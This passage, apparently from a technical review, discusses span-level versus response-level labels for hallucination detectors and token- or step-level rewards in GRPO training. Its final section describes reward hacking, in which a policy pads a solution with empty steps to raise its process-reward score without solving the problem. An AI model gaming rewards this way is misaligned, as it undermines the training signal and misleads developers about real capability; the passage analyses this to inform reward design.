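Omissions happen when annotators don't notice an error or don't think it worth marking, though they would agree that it is one. They are especially likely with long source texts such as those in TRIVIA+. Some of Wu and colleagues' annotators did the opposite, marking very short spans as irrelevant because they were unusually careful or strict. The researchers dropped irrelevance spans shorter than five words before training that reward model.

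In other cases, annotators notice the same things but judge them differently, often because they apply different criteria. Valjakka and colleagues separate two criteria that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness requires the reference to support every claim in an answer. Factual correctness requires only that no claim contradicts the reference and that no specific claim is false. Suppose the question is when CC was born and the reference contains only the date. An answer that gives the right date and adds that she was born in Texas is factually correct but not faithful, because the reference doesn't mention Texas. Two annotators applying different criteria could therefore give this answer opposite labels without either making a mistake.

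Valjakka and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of model-written answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge's labels agreed better with the human labels when the criterion in the prompt was factual correctness rather than faithfulness. The improvement came largely from fewer false alarms.

Differences in criteria become a bigger problem when researchers pool datasets. SHAM-Bench combines 6,461 test examples from six existing human-labelled datasets without re-annotating them. In its summarization data, annotators marked 3% of the words in RAGTruth responses and 46.6% in responses from an older dataset. Huang and Lane attribute such differences to both the annotation guidelines and the models that wrote the text. The older summaries came from much weaker models, so guidelines can't explain the whole gap.

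Another of the six datasets sorts spans into questionable, benign and unwanted hallucinations. Huang and Lane merged these categories, which makes the data easier to use but hides cases where the annotators were unsure. They report that ambiguous boundaries and noisy labels still make span-level evaluation difficult.

### Reducing disagreement

Labeling whole sentences or responses instead of spans removes most disagreements about boundaries. If one annotator marks "2002" and another marks "born in 2002", both have marked the same sentence. However, these larger units also include correct text, and they don't help if one annotator missed the error or used a different criterion.

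Using several annotators helps with omissions, but it matters how researchers combine their marks. Suppose each of three annotators notices 70% of the errors, independently of the others. Keeping everything that anyone marked would then catch 97% of the errors, while a majority vote would catch only 78%. However, a majority vote is better at removing stray words and false alarms.

In the first round of annotation for TRIVIA+, two people labelled each sentence. Two more joined only if the first two disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority, which limited the cost of extra votes. For the second round, Chen and colleagues used a statistical model of each person's error rate to identify and remove the weakest annotators, then collected three votes per sentence.

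Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. In TRIVIA+, annotators were right 89% of the time when they agreed. With an individual accuracy of 77% and independent errors, they would have been right at least 92% of the time, which suggests that some sentences misled both of them.

Soft labels preserve disagreement between annotators instead of resolving it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, included tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm, which may have no single correct answer. Some systems predicted the distribution of judgments across a group, and others predicted each annotator's judgment. A developer who can predict that 40% of people would object to a response can decide whether that is enough to block it, but this approach requires several judgments of the same text.

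Huang and colleagues responded to low agreement among their annotators with a more lenient score, MaxIoU, which compares a prediction with the single annotation it matches best. A detector that marks "2002" then gets full credit if any annotator marked exactly that, even if that annotator made a mistake.

### Why imprecise boundaries can still be useful

A training set can still be useful when annotators disagree on boundaries, because a detector can average over their differences across many examples. Let $q$ be the share of annotators who would mark a particular token, and suppose each training example has marks from one annotator, chosen at random. The average cross-entropy loss is then smallest when the detector gives the token a score of $q$. With enough similar examples, a detector trained on single annotations therefore learns roughly the same scores as one trained on soft labels.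 If all annotators mark the year and 40% also mark "born in", the scores approach 1.0 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 flags only the year.

Averaging labels doesn't help a detector catch mistakes that most annotators overlook. If only 30% of people notice a kind of mistake, its score approaches 0.3 and the detector won't flag it at that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch the mistake but would also flag "born in". Averaging also doesn't help if all the annotators apply the same wrong criterion, because their labels agree and the detector learns that criterion.

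Chen and colleagues measured how much wrong labels harm a detector. They fine-tuned a language model on response-level labels from TRIVIA+, then repeated the training with 15% of the labels wrong. They introduced the errors in three ways, two of which used real disagreements between annotators. F1 on clean test data fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. This is only indirect evidence about spans because the errors were in labels for whole responses, but a wrong response label is a more serious error than a span boundary that is two words too wide.

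Imprecise boundaries cause more trouble in test data, where they limit a detector's measured performance. On Mu-SHROOM's English test set, the best system from Huang and colleagues had an IoU of 0.61, slightly above the 0.56 that a typical annotator reached against the majority of the others. Above the annotators' level, a higher score may only mean that a detector better predicts where most annotators begin and end their marks.

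## Whether span labels train better detectors

A detector can average over annotators' disagreements about boundaries, but span labels may still be no better for training than one judgment per response. A fair test would be to train the same detector on the same text and change only the labels. Few studies do this. Most compare complete methods that also differ in their features, models or training procedures.

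### Changing only the labels

The closest comparison comes from researchers at Huawei. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read a source text and a response, decide whether the response contains a hallucination, and list the unsupported spans. They used the summarization and question-answering parts of RAGTruth, whose annotators had highlighted unsupported passages. The model learned by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with the reward

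$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{F1}_{\text{span}} & \text{if the format is valid and the verdict is right}\\ 1 & \text{if only the format is valid}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\text{F1}_{\text{span}}$ measures the overlap between the predicted and annotated characters. If the annotator marked "born in 2002" and the model marks "2002", a correct verdict earns 1.5. If the model marks only text that the annotator left alone, it earns 1, the same as for a wrong verdict. In the response-only version, the model still lists spans, but the reward depends only on the verdict.

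| Training of Qwen3-4B | Span F1 | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.33 | 74.58 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.58 | 66.37 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 44.43 | 77.40 |
| Reward for the verdict and the spans | 50.38 | 78.08 |

Span labels clearly helped the model locate errors, but rewarding the verdict alone had already raised span F1 by 7.1 points, more than the 6.0 points the span reward added. This fits the view that a model can partly learn to locate errors from response-level labels.

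Span labels added only 0.68 points to the F1 score for detecting whether a response contains any error. Based on the published precision and recall, the model trained with the span reward caught 675 of the 943 hallucinated test responses and raised 111 false alarms, while the response-only model caught 686 and raised 143. The gain therefore came from fewer false alarms, not from catching more hallucinated responses. It was also only about twice the size of an effect from unrelated data, since adding comparisons of creative writing to the training data lowered response F1 by 0.33 points.

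Plain fine-tuning still scored higher on question answering, with a span F1 of 61.26 against 53.63 and a response F1 of 70.48 against 67.75. It did badly on the third part of RAGTruth, turning structured data into text, which the researchers had left out of training. Response F1 there was 65.09 after fine-tuning, compared with 85.41 for the untrained model and 83.94 with the span reward. The training method therefore mattered more than the choice of labels.

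Training on span labels alone can make whole-text judgments worse. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect propaganda in news and social media posts, using one of four sets of labels: whether a text is propaganda, that label plus the techniques used, the spans alone, or everything together. Training on spans alone could weaken the yes-or-no decision, while training on everything gave the best results overall. A text in the dataset counts as propaganda if it contains at least one marked span, so the span labels already include the information needed for that decision. The decision probably suffers because a model trained only to list spans isn't trained to give a verdict. Anyone who has span labels can derive response-level labels from them without more annotation and train on both.

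In medical coding, where a model assigns standard codes to patient records, local labels helped more. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) reports that F1 on whole documents rose from 36.8 to 43.9 when the training examples also included the evidence for each code. A record can have many codes, so a label that links a phrase to a code probably resolves more uncertainty than one that marks an error in a short answer. Adding separate span examples raised F1 further, to 48.9, but it also gave the model more training data.

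An older result is harder to interpret. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) trained one reward model to judge segments of image descriptions and another to judge sentences. The segment-level model was 83.9% accurate and the sentence-level model 79.2%, but each was tested on its own unit, so the sentence-level task may have been harder.

### Finding made-up entities in long answers

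Obeso and colleagues show that a detector trained on fine-grained labels can work well on long answers that mix true and false details. To get the labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out the entities in each answer and check them using web search. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

A person independently labelled 50 of these entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a larger check, the researchers planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every planted error it selected for checking, and it missed the other 175 because it never selected them.

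In training, an error that Claude missed counts as correct text. To limit the damage, the loss gives tokens inside annotated entities a weight $w_i$ of 10 and all other tokens a weight of 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(p_i, y_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \ell\Big(\max_{i \in s} p_i,\; y_s\Big)$$

The first sum covers all tokens and the second covers the annotated spans $s$. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so only the second sum counts by the end. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. They contribute 59 to the first sum, mostly because of "born" and "in", but only 0.11 to the second. If the entity is correct, the second sum requires all its tokens to score low.

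The researchers trained a linear probe and a stronger version with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B. The baselines measure the model's uncertainty, for example by how much ten sampled continuations differ in meaning.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
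| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes outperform the uncertainty measures by a wide margin, but the uncertainty measures don't learn from labels, so the probes' lead isn't evidence that fine-grained labels train better detectors than response-level ones. The comparison lacks a probe trained on one label per answer and tested on the same entities.

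One baseline did learn from coarser labels. The model was asked whether a given sentence in its answer contained a hallucination, then fine-tuned on the correct replies. Its AUC on long answers was between 0.58 and 0.68 without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning improved it only slightly. However, a model that answers questions about its own text differs from a probe in many ways besides the labels.

Even the best probe is not reliable enough for many uses. At a threshold that flagged 10% of correct entities, it caught 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. When the researchers used probes to stop doubtful answers to short questions, they had to give up about half of the correct answers to reduce hallucinations meaningfully.

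### What carries over from one kind of text to another

Short answers are much easier to label, because a trivia answer contains one entity that a language model can compare with a reference. The resulting labels are effectively response-level. Obeso and colleagues found that they don't fully replace labels on long answers. When tested on long answers, linear probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long ones, however many examples they had. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones. The two training sets also differ in length and style, so the gap isn't due to the labels alone.

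The probes also worked on mathematics, although their training data contained none. The researchers used the highest token score in each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong, so this test did not measure whether the probe found the faulty step. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the best uncertainty measure did about as well as the linear probe (0.852 against 0.845).

When a probe built on one model was tested on another model's answers, its AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers. A Mistral probe trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B also came within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own answers. Each new model therefore needs a new probe but not always new labels, so developers can spread the cost of annotation over several models.

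Entity labels fit some errors poorly. In the phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real and the year is plausible, but the claim may still be false. Claude sometimes labelled such a phrase as a single entity. Half of the labelled spans had five tokens or fewer, but one in ten had about 13 or more.

### Token-trained against answer-trained detectors

Furumai and colleagues compared a detector trained on token labels with others trained on whole answers. Their detector, CORTEX, checks whether an answer is based on a set of retrieved documents. An open model reads the answer twice, once with the documents and once without, and a small neural network scores each token from the change in its activations:

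$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

The documents should affect a supported token more coherently than a hallucinated one. But a token can also depend on them indirectly, through earlier parts of the answer. CORTEX therefore has a second input, which subtracts the changes in earlier tokens, weighted by token $i$'s attention to them. A final step smooths the scores, because hallucinated tokens usually occur next to each other.

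CORTEX scores an answer by its highest token score. The next table gives the answer-level AUC, averaged over three models used to read the answers. RAGLens and SAPLMA are earlier detectors that also use internal activations.

| Test data | CORTEX (token labels) | RAGLens (answer labels) | SAPLMA (answer labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions only | 0.898 | 0.888 | 0.851 |
| HalluRAG | 0.861 | 0.871 | 0.860 |

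CORTEX and RAGLens both average 0.879 across the two datasets. CORTEX did better on RAGTruth, where people marked the spans, while RAGLens did better on HalluRAG, where CORTEX learned from sentence labels copied onto every token. These results are consistent with token labels helping only when they are precise, but the datasets also differ in answer length and the quality of the retrieved documents.

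The three detectors use different features, which can matter more than the labels. With Qwen on RAGTruth, removing CORTEX's smoothing and second input lowered its answer-level AUC from 0.908 to 0.885 with the same labels. Furumai and colleagues suggest that judging a whole answer may also require information that no single token provides. Simple methods do well at that task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth for probes that average over the response and learn only from response-level labels. That test included summaries and data-to-text responses, so the figures are not directly comparable with CORTEX's.

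CORTEX had the highest token-level AUC on both datasets with all three models. But for that test the researchers adapted the other methods to score tokens, so the result is evidence for CORTEX's features rather than for token labels.

### Detecting an error without locating it

In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors that recognize faulty responses also mark the faulty text. The responses were answers that models gave after using a tool, such as a weather service. The researchers planted many of the errors by editing the tool's output or the answer, so they knew where those errors were. They counted a predicted span as correct only if its IoU with the annotated span was above 0.75.

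| Detector | Trained on ToolHACE | Response F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| ModernBERT-base | Yes | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B with a detection head | Yes | 91.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Yes | 95.4 | 79.0 |

ModernBERT and GPT-4o had almost the same span F1, but their response F1 differed by 30 points. This is partly because the span score covers only hallucinated responses for which the detector also identified the right type of error, so the two detectors' span scores were computed on different examples. The small Llama detector shows more clearly that response F1 doesn't measure span accuracy, because it usually marks the wrong text and its response F1 doesn't reflect this.

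Ivanov and colleagues also compared span and token classifiers within Lookback Lens, a method that uses a model's attention to the source and to its own answer. When both were logistic regressions trained on the same data, the span classifier had an average span F1 of 3.2, compared with 24.0 for the token classifier. The span classifier flagged nearly every response, whether or not it was correct. A more flexible token classifier, XGBoost, reached 30.0.

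All three classifiers learned from the same annotations, so this comparison favours token-level prediction, whatever unit the annotators mark. Response F1 differed little among them, at 25.0, 28.3 and 26.7. Both token classifiers had a span F1 below 1 when the answer contradicted a value in the tool's output, the same kind of error as a wrong year.

Like Wu and colleagues, Ivanov and colleagues use response-level labels for missing information, which a detector that only labels tokens cannot report.

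### Stopping a response in time

Localization matters most when a detector has to act while the model is still writing. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out that some monitors are trained on complete responses but used on incomplete ones. These monitors are more accurate when they have more text, so they tend to stop a harmful response late.

Li and colleagues trained a monitor on both token and response-level labels, with a third term in the loss to keep the two predictions consistent:

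$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c + c\,m)$$

Here $c$ is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and $m$ is the highest token score. If $c$ is 0.9, this loss term is 1.27 when $m$ is 0.2 and 0.09 when $m$ is 0.9, so a response predicted to be harmful needs at least one high-scoring token to keep the term low. If $c$ is close to 0, the term is small whatever $m$ is, and only the loss on the token labels penalizes high scores on harmless tokens.

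The monitor's F1, averaged over harmful and harmless responses, was above 0.95 after reading an average of 18% of each response. However, the monitor also reads the prompt, which gives it a strong clue before the response begins, because about 99% of the harmful responses in the dataset answered harmful prompts, compared with 37% of the harmless ones. The token labels are also rough, because a language model labelled each sentence and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful ones.

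A more direct test measures how many tokens pass between the start of an error and the alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports this delay for the first hallucination in each RAGTruth response, with thresholds set so that each detector raised one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average.

| Detector | Average delay when it catches the error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
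| Linear, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a running total | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The last detector adds up evidence with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the network's logit for token $t$, and $k$ is halfway between the average logits of correct and hallucinated tokens. Suppose each correct token lowers the total by 1, each hallucinated token raises it by 1, and the alarm goes off at 4. The total stays at 0 during correct text, so one stray high score doesn't trigger the alarm, but four hallucinated tokens in a row do.

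Most of the improvement came from scoring individual tokens better. Replacing the linear model with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding the running total cut it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's further gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Itkin also estimated that no detector using his features could average a delay of less than about 1.3 tokens, because keeping false alarms to one per 100 tokens requires about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units of evidence and the features provide at most 3.5 per hallucinated token.

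The delays in the table exclude errors the detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even an 11-token delay is often too long, because the median hallucinated span in RAGTruth is only five tokens, as Itkin (2026) reports in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. The false-alarm rate is per token, and responses average about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70% of correct responses would set one off. They probably cluster, which would lower that share.

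All of these detectors learned from token-level labels, so the study doesn't show that response-level labels would cause longer delays. Anthropic's probes, trained on labels for whole exchanges, also score text as a model writes it. But measuring the delay requires knowing where each error starts, so even a developer who trains only on response-level labels needs some test data with marked spans.

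## Whether finer rewards train better models at equal cost

In reinforcement learning, finer scores are meant to direct each update at the tokens responsible for a solution's success or failure. Producing those scores takes compute, which a developer could instead use for more updates with one reward per solution. The theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie doesn't settle which use of compute is better, because it concerns the number of labelled solutions rather than the amount of compute.

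### Why GRPO gives every token the same credit

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples $G$ solutions to the same problem. A program gives solution $g$ a reward $R_g$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The solution's advantage is

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, $\text{std}(R)$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

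GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit because nothing in its formula varies from token to token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward from each point in the text, so PPO's advantages can differ between tokens. GRPO leaves out the critic to save memory.

A Monte Carlo reward can give different segments of a solution different credit. Like Math-Shepherd, it uses sampled continuations to estimate the chance of success, here at each segment boundary. A segment's credit is the change in that estimate from its start to its end.

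| Point in the solution | Successful continuations | Estimated chance | Credit for the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | |
| End of segment 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| End of segment 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Adding these credits to an advantage of −0.58 gives −0.33 for the first segment and −1.08 for the second, so training still discourages both, but the second much more. With four continuations per cut, chance alone could easily produce a change of 0.25, so the method relies on such errors averaging out over many solutions. The detoxification experiment by Wu, Hu and colleagues used sentence rewards of the same form, with a toxicity score in place of the chance of success.

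### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra information is worth its cost. They completed 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and used four of these models, all from the Qwen family, to test dense rewards at equal cost. Before each study, they preregistered their hypotheses, main comparisons and the margin within which they would call two methods equivalent, though in the project's own repository rather than a public registry.

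The experiments used two budgets: the number of tokens generated during training, including continuations, and the hours of GPU time. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on MATH problems with numeric answers under a budget of 12.25 million tokens. Computing the Monte Carlo reward required cutting each solution at five points and sampling four continuations from each point. These continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens, so the budget allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for GRPO with outcome rewards alone.

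| What the comparison held equal | Monte Carlo reward compared with outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points ahead |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points behind |
| Training time | 7.8 points behind |

The points are percentage points of accuracy on 200 problems not used in training. Each update helped slightly more with the Monte Carlo reward, but not by enough to make up for the much smaller number of updates. The gap is smaller when measured by training time because the software generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them. The token budget was used up in 0.14 hours with the Monte Carlo reward and 0.43 hours without it.

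Even the finer reward's lead at an equal number of updates depended on the training recipe. In a separate study with a higher learning rate, adding the Monte Carlo reward with a low weight kept accuracy within three points of outcome-only GRPO, while a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

The 14.3-point gap is also partly due to a limit of 380 tokens per solution. At first, 73% of the solutions hit that limit, so the model partly learned to finish within it. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

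### Cheaper estimates of progress

Sampling fewer continuations narrowed the gap without closing it. Singh and colleagues compared three versions on twelve new random seeds, again with the shorter limit:

| Continuations per cut | Gap at equal tokens | Gap at equal time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The equal-time comparisons stop when the faster method has used up its tokens, which happens early in training. A further study used the longer limit and gave four variants as much time as outcome-only GRPO needed to spend its whole token budget. None of them did better than outcome-only GRPO:

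- The reward with four continuations per cut was 3.3 points behind.
- The reward with one continuation was 1.1 points behind, but with an interval from 2.8 behind to 0.5 ahead, so it may have been just as good.
- Training on the continuations instead of discarding them was 5.2 points behind, because the larger updates took so long.
- A variant modelled on a method called VinePPO, which takes four optimizer steps on each batch, was 1.1 points behind.

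The last result doesn't refute the original VinePPO, which samples nine continuations at every reasoning step and uses a different training recipe. Using that recipe, its developers reported better results than GRPO's.

A critic needs no continuations. The researchers fitted a linear model to the policy's internal activations to predict success from each point in a solution. With the same number of tokens, one version of this critic ended 0.7 points ahead of outcome-only GRPO and another ended 0.4 points behind. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and with the same training time the two versions were 0.7 and 1.2 points behind GRPO.

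### Why a promising gradient test isn't enough

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes first check whether a reward's update points in a direction that should raise accuracy. One such measure is the update's efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\langle u, \hat h\rangle\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

Here $u$ is the update and $\hat h$ is an estimate of the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. The efficiency is high when updates consistently point in that direction and contain little noise. The Monte Carlo reward with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient per update as outcome-only GRPO, but only 0.15 times as efficient per generated token.

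Singh and colleagues used these figures to make forecasts. They assumed that a reward 0.45 times as efficient per token would need the full budget to match the accuracy that outcome-only GRPO reaches with 45% of it.

| Continuations per cut | Efficiency per token | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 27.5% | 26.3% |

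The test ranked the rewards correctly but overestimated how well each would do. For the two critics, it predicted average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points, while the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. Errors of this size matter when the possible gain is only a point or two. The test describes a single step from the initial model, whereas training takes many steps and the model changes as it goes. In the study with the higher learning rate, the heavily weighted reward stayed almost perfectly aligned with the reference direction while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

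The researchers got a small gain by using the same compute to choose better problems. At equal tokens, training on problems the model was predicted to solve about half the time raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. Doubling the initial learning rate of outcome-only GRPO brought it within half a point of these results, so a small gain over GRPO may only mean that the baseline was learning too slowly.

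All of this evidence comes from short training runs of small models on mathematics. The dense rewards also came from the same answer check as the baseline's reward. Human step labels could capture what this check misses, such as faulty reasoning behind a right answer. A trained PRM can also score steps without sampling continuations. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against Monte Carlo rewards than against step labels.

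### Token rewards from an existing PRM

Results are much more favourable to fine-grained rewards in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* by Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026). Their method, process-to-token attribution (P2T), takes a PRM's score for a step and estimates how much each token contributed to it. The influence of token $i$ is the change in the score when a neutral padding token takes its place:

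$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

$R$ is the PRM's score, $E$ is the text as a sequence of vectors, $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for the padding token. Replacing the tokens one at a time would require a separate PRM run for each token. The approximation on the right uses the gradient to estimate every token's influence with one forward and one backward pass.

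If the step's score is $R_s$, each token in it gets the reward

$$R_i = R_s\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right)$$

with $\eta = 0.5$. Suppose the PRM gives −0.8 to the sentence with CC's wrong birth year, and "02" accounts for 60% of the total influence. That token gets $-0.8 \times 1.3 = -1.04$, while a token with 2% of the influence gets −0.81. The method therefore adds some emphasis within a step but still penalizes the correct words in it.

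GRPO adds these rewards to its usual advantages. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

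In a separate comparison on mathematics and code, P2T also beat PRIME, by 40.7 to 36.0.

Part of the gain comes from information the PRM supplies, which the GRPO baseline lacks. For the first model in the table, Wu and colleagues separated this contribution from the effect of finer credit. Giving every token its step's score raised accuracy from 48.0 to 50.6, and dividing the same scores among tokens raised it to 53.8. The result also depends on the PRM, since P2T reached only 50.0 with the weakest of three.

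The experiments used the same training settings with and without P2T but did not equalize compute. P2T has to run a PRM on every solution, which takes compute beyond what was used to train the PRM. Still, on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, P2T matched GRPO's best accuracy in a third to a quarter of the steps. For that model, it would save compute as long as running the PRM less than tripled the compute per step. That seems achievable because P2T samples no continuations, but a direct comparison at equal GPU time would be more convincing.

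### Dividing one preference score among sentences

When the only reward is a preference model's score for the whole response, there are no step scores to refine. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a score in two stages. It first replaces each sentence with several variants and uses the resulting changes in score to give each sentence a share of the original score. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens.

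In training, the resulting weight $w_t$ adjusts the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\lambda$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and clipping keeps the ratio within fixed limits. With an advantage of −1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with twice the average weight gets −1.5 and one with half the average weight gets −0.75, if both ratios are within the limits. The weights are never negative, so they can't reverse the sign of the advantage. So in a badly rated answer about CC, "Rainbow" would still become less likely, though perhaps by less than "02".

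GPT-4o-mini compared answers from the trained models. One baseline was PPO with one score per response. The other two, ABC and SCAR, divide that score directly among tokens. ABC uses the reward model's attention weights, while SCAR estimates each token's average contribution.

| S2T-RLHF compared with | Gemma-2-2B, wins and losses | Qwen3-4B, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 58.1% and 28.4% | 56.8% and 29.8% |
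| ABC | 50.9% and 31.8% | 50.9% and 31.5% |
| SCAR | 45.6% and 35.3% | 46.3% and 35.6% |

With a larger Gemma policy and a reward model as the judge, S2T-RLHF beat the single-score baseline on all five datasets, but it lost three of its ten comparisons with ABC and SCAR.

Every method had the same number of updates but not the same compute. Each step took 21.2 seconds with S2T-RLHF and 11.7 seconds with a single score. Scoring the altered responses accounted for most of this 81.5% increase. In the same time, the baseline could have made about 1.8 times as many updates, and the study doesn't show whether the extra updates would have closed the gap.

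Chen and colleagues also warn that the finest rewards can make training less stable. When they adjusted only the tokens and gave all sentences equal shares, the model drifted further from its starting point than in the other versions. In one run with a high learning rate, the training reward of both ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* found that token rewards worked less well than step rewards for agents, possibly because of noise.

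P2T improved with token-level rewards, perhaps because it starts with scores from a process reward model trained to judge steps and keeps each token's reward close to its step's score. A preference model gives one score to a whole response, which contains much less information about where the response went wrong.

### The step rewards already inside GRPO

Outcome-only GRPO assigns somewhat finer rewards than its formula suggests. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that it already assigns a kind of step reward whenever several solutions in a group begin with the same tokens.

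Suppose GRPO samples four answers about CC. Three begin "She was born in 20", and one of these is right. The fourth begins differently and is also right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The shared opening gets one update of +1 and two of −1, a total of −1.

Suppose the opening had its own process reward, equal to the average outcome of the answers that contain it. That average is 1/3, so the advantage is $(1/3 - 1/2)/0.5 = -1/3$. Applied to all three copies, it also adds up to −1. The two calculations give the same update because the probability of a token depends only on the text before it, which is the same in all three answers. In effect, the answers already serve as Monte Carlo continuations of their shared opening, so no extra sampling is needed.

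The proof assumes that the model makes one update per batch and that the loss averages over all tokens in the group. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six solutions per problem, 99.8% of the groups contained some shared opening, though a single shared token was enough to count. The shared part grew as training made the solutions more alike. After a solution diverges from the others, all its remaining tokens get the same credit. The proof therefore doesn't help with an error late in a long, unique solution, where a PRM or extra continuations could still add information.

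The example also shows a weakness of GRPO. The shared opening becomes less likely even though one of the right answers uses it, and the effect is three times as strong because three answers contain it. The paper's correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of solutions that share the text up to and including that token. It beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, across two models, two training settings and five benchmarks. It also reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps and added about ten seconds to a training run. Some benchmarks are small, so individual differences are uncertain, but λ-GRPO adds so little time that it is a good baseline for any method that adds explicit step rewards.

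### How a policy can exploit step rewards

A policy trained on step rewards may learn to collect them without solving the problem. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives 1 to a correct step and 0 to a wrong one, and a solution has two correct steps followed by a wrong one. The policy could earn more reward by adding seven empty steps, such as "Let us continue carefully", because they contain no errors.

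| Reward for the solution | Without the empty steps | With the empty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | 2 | 9 |
| Mean of step scores | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Lowest step score | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 0 | 0 |

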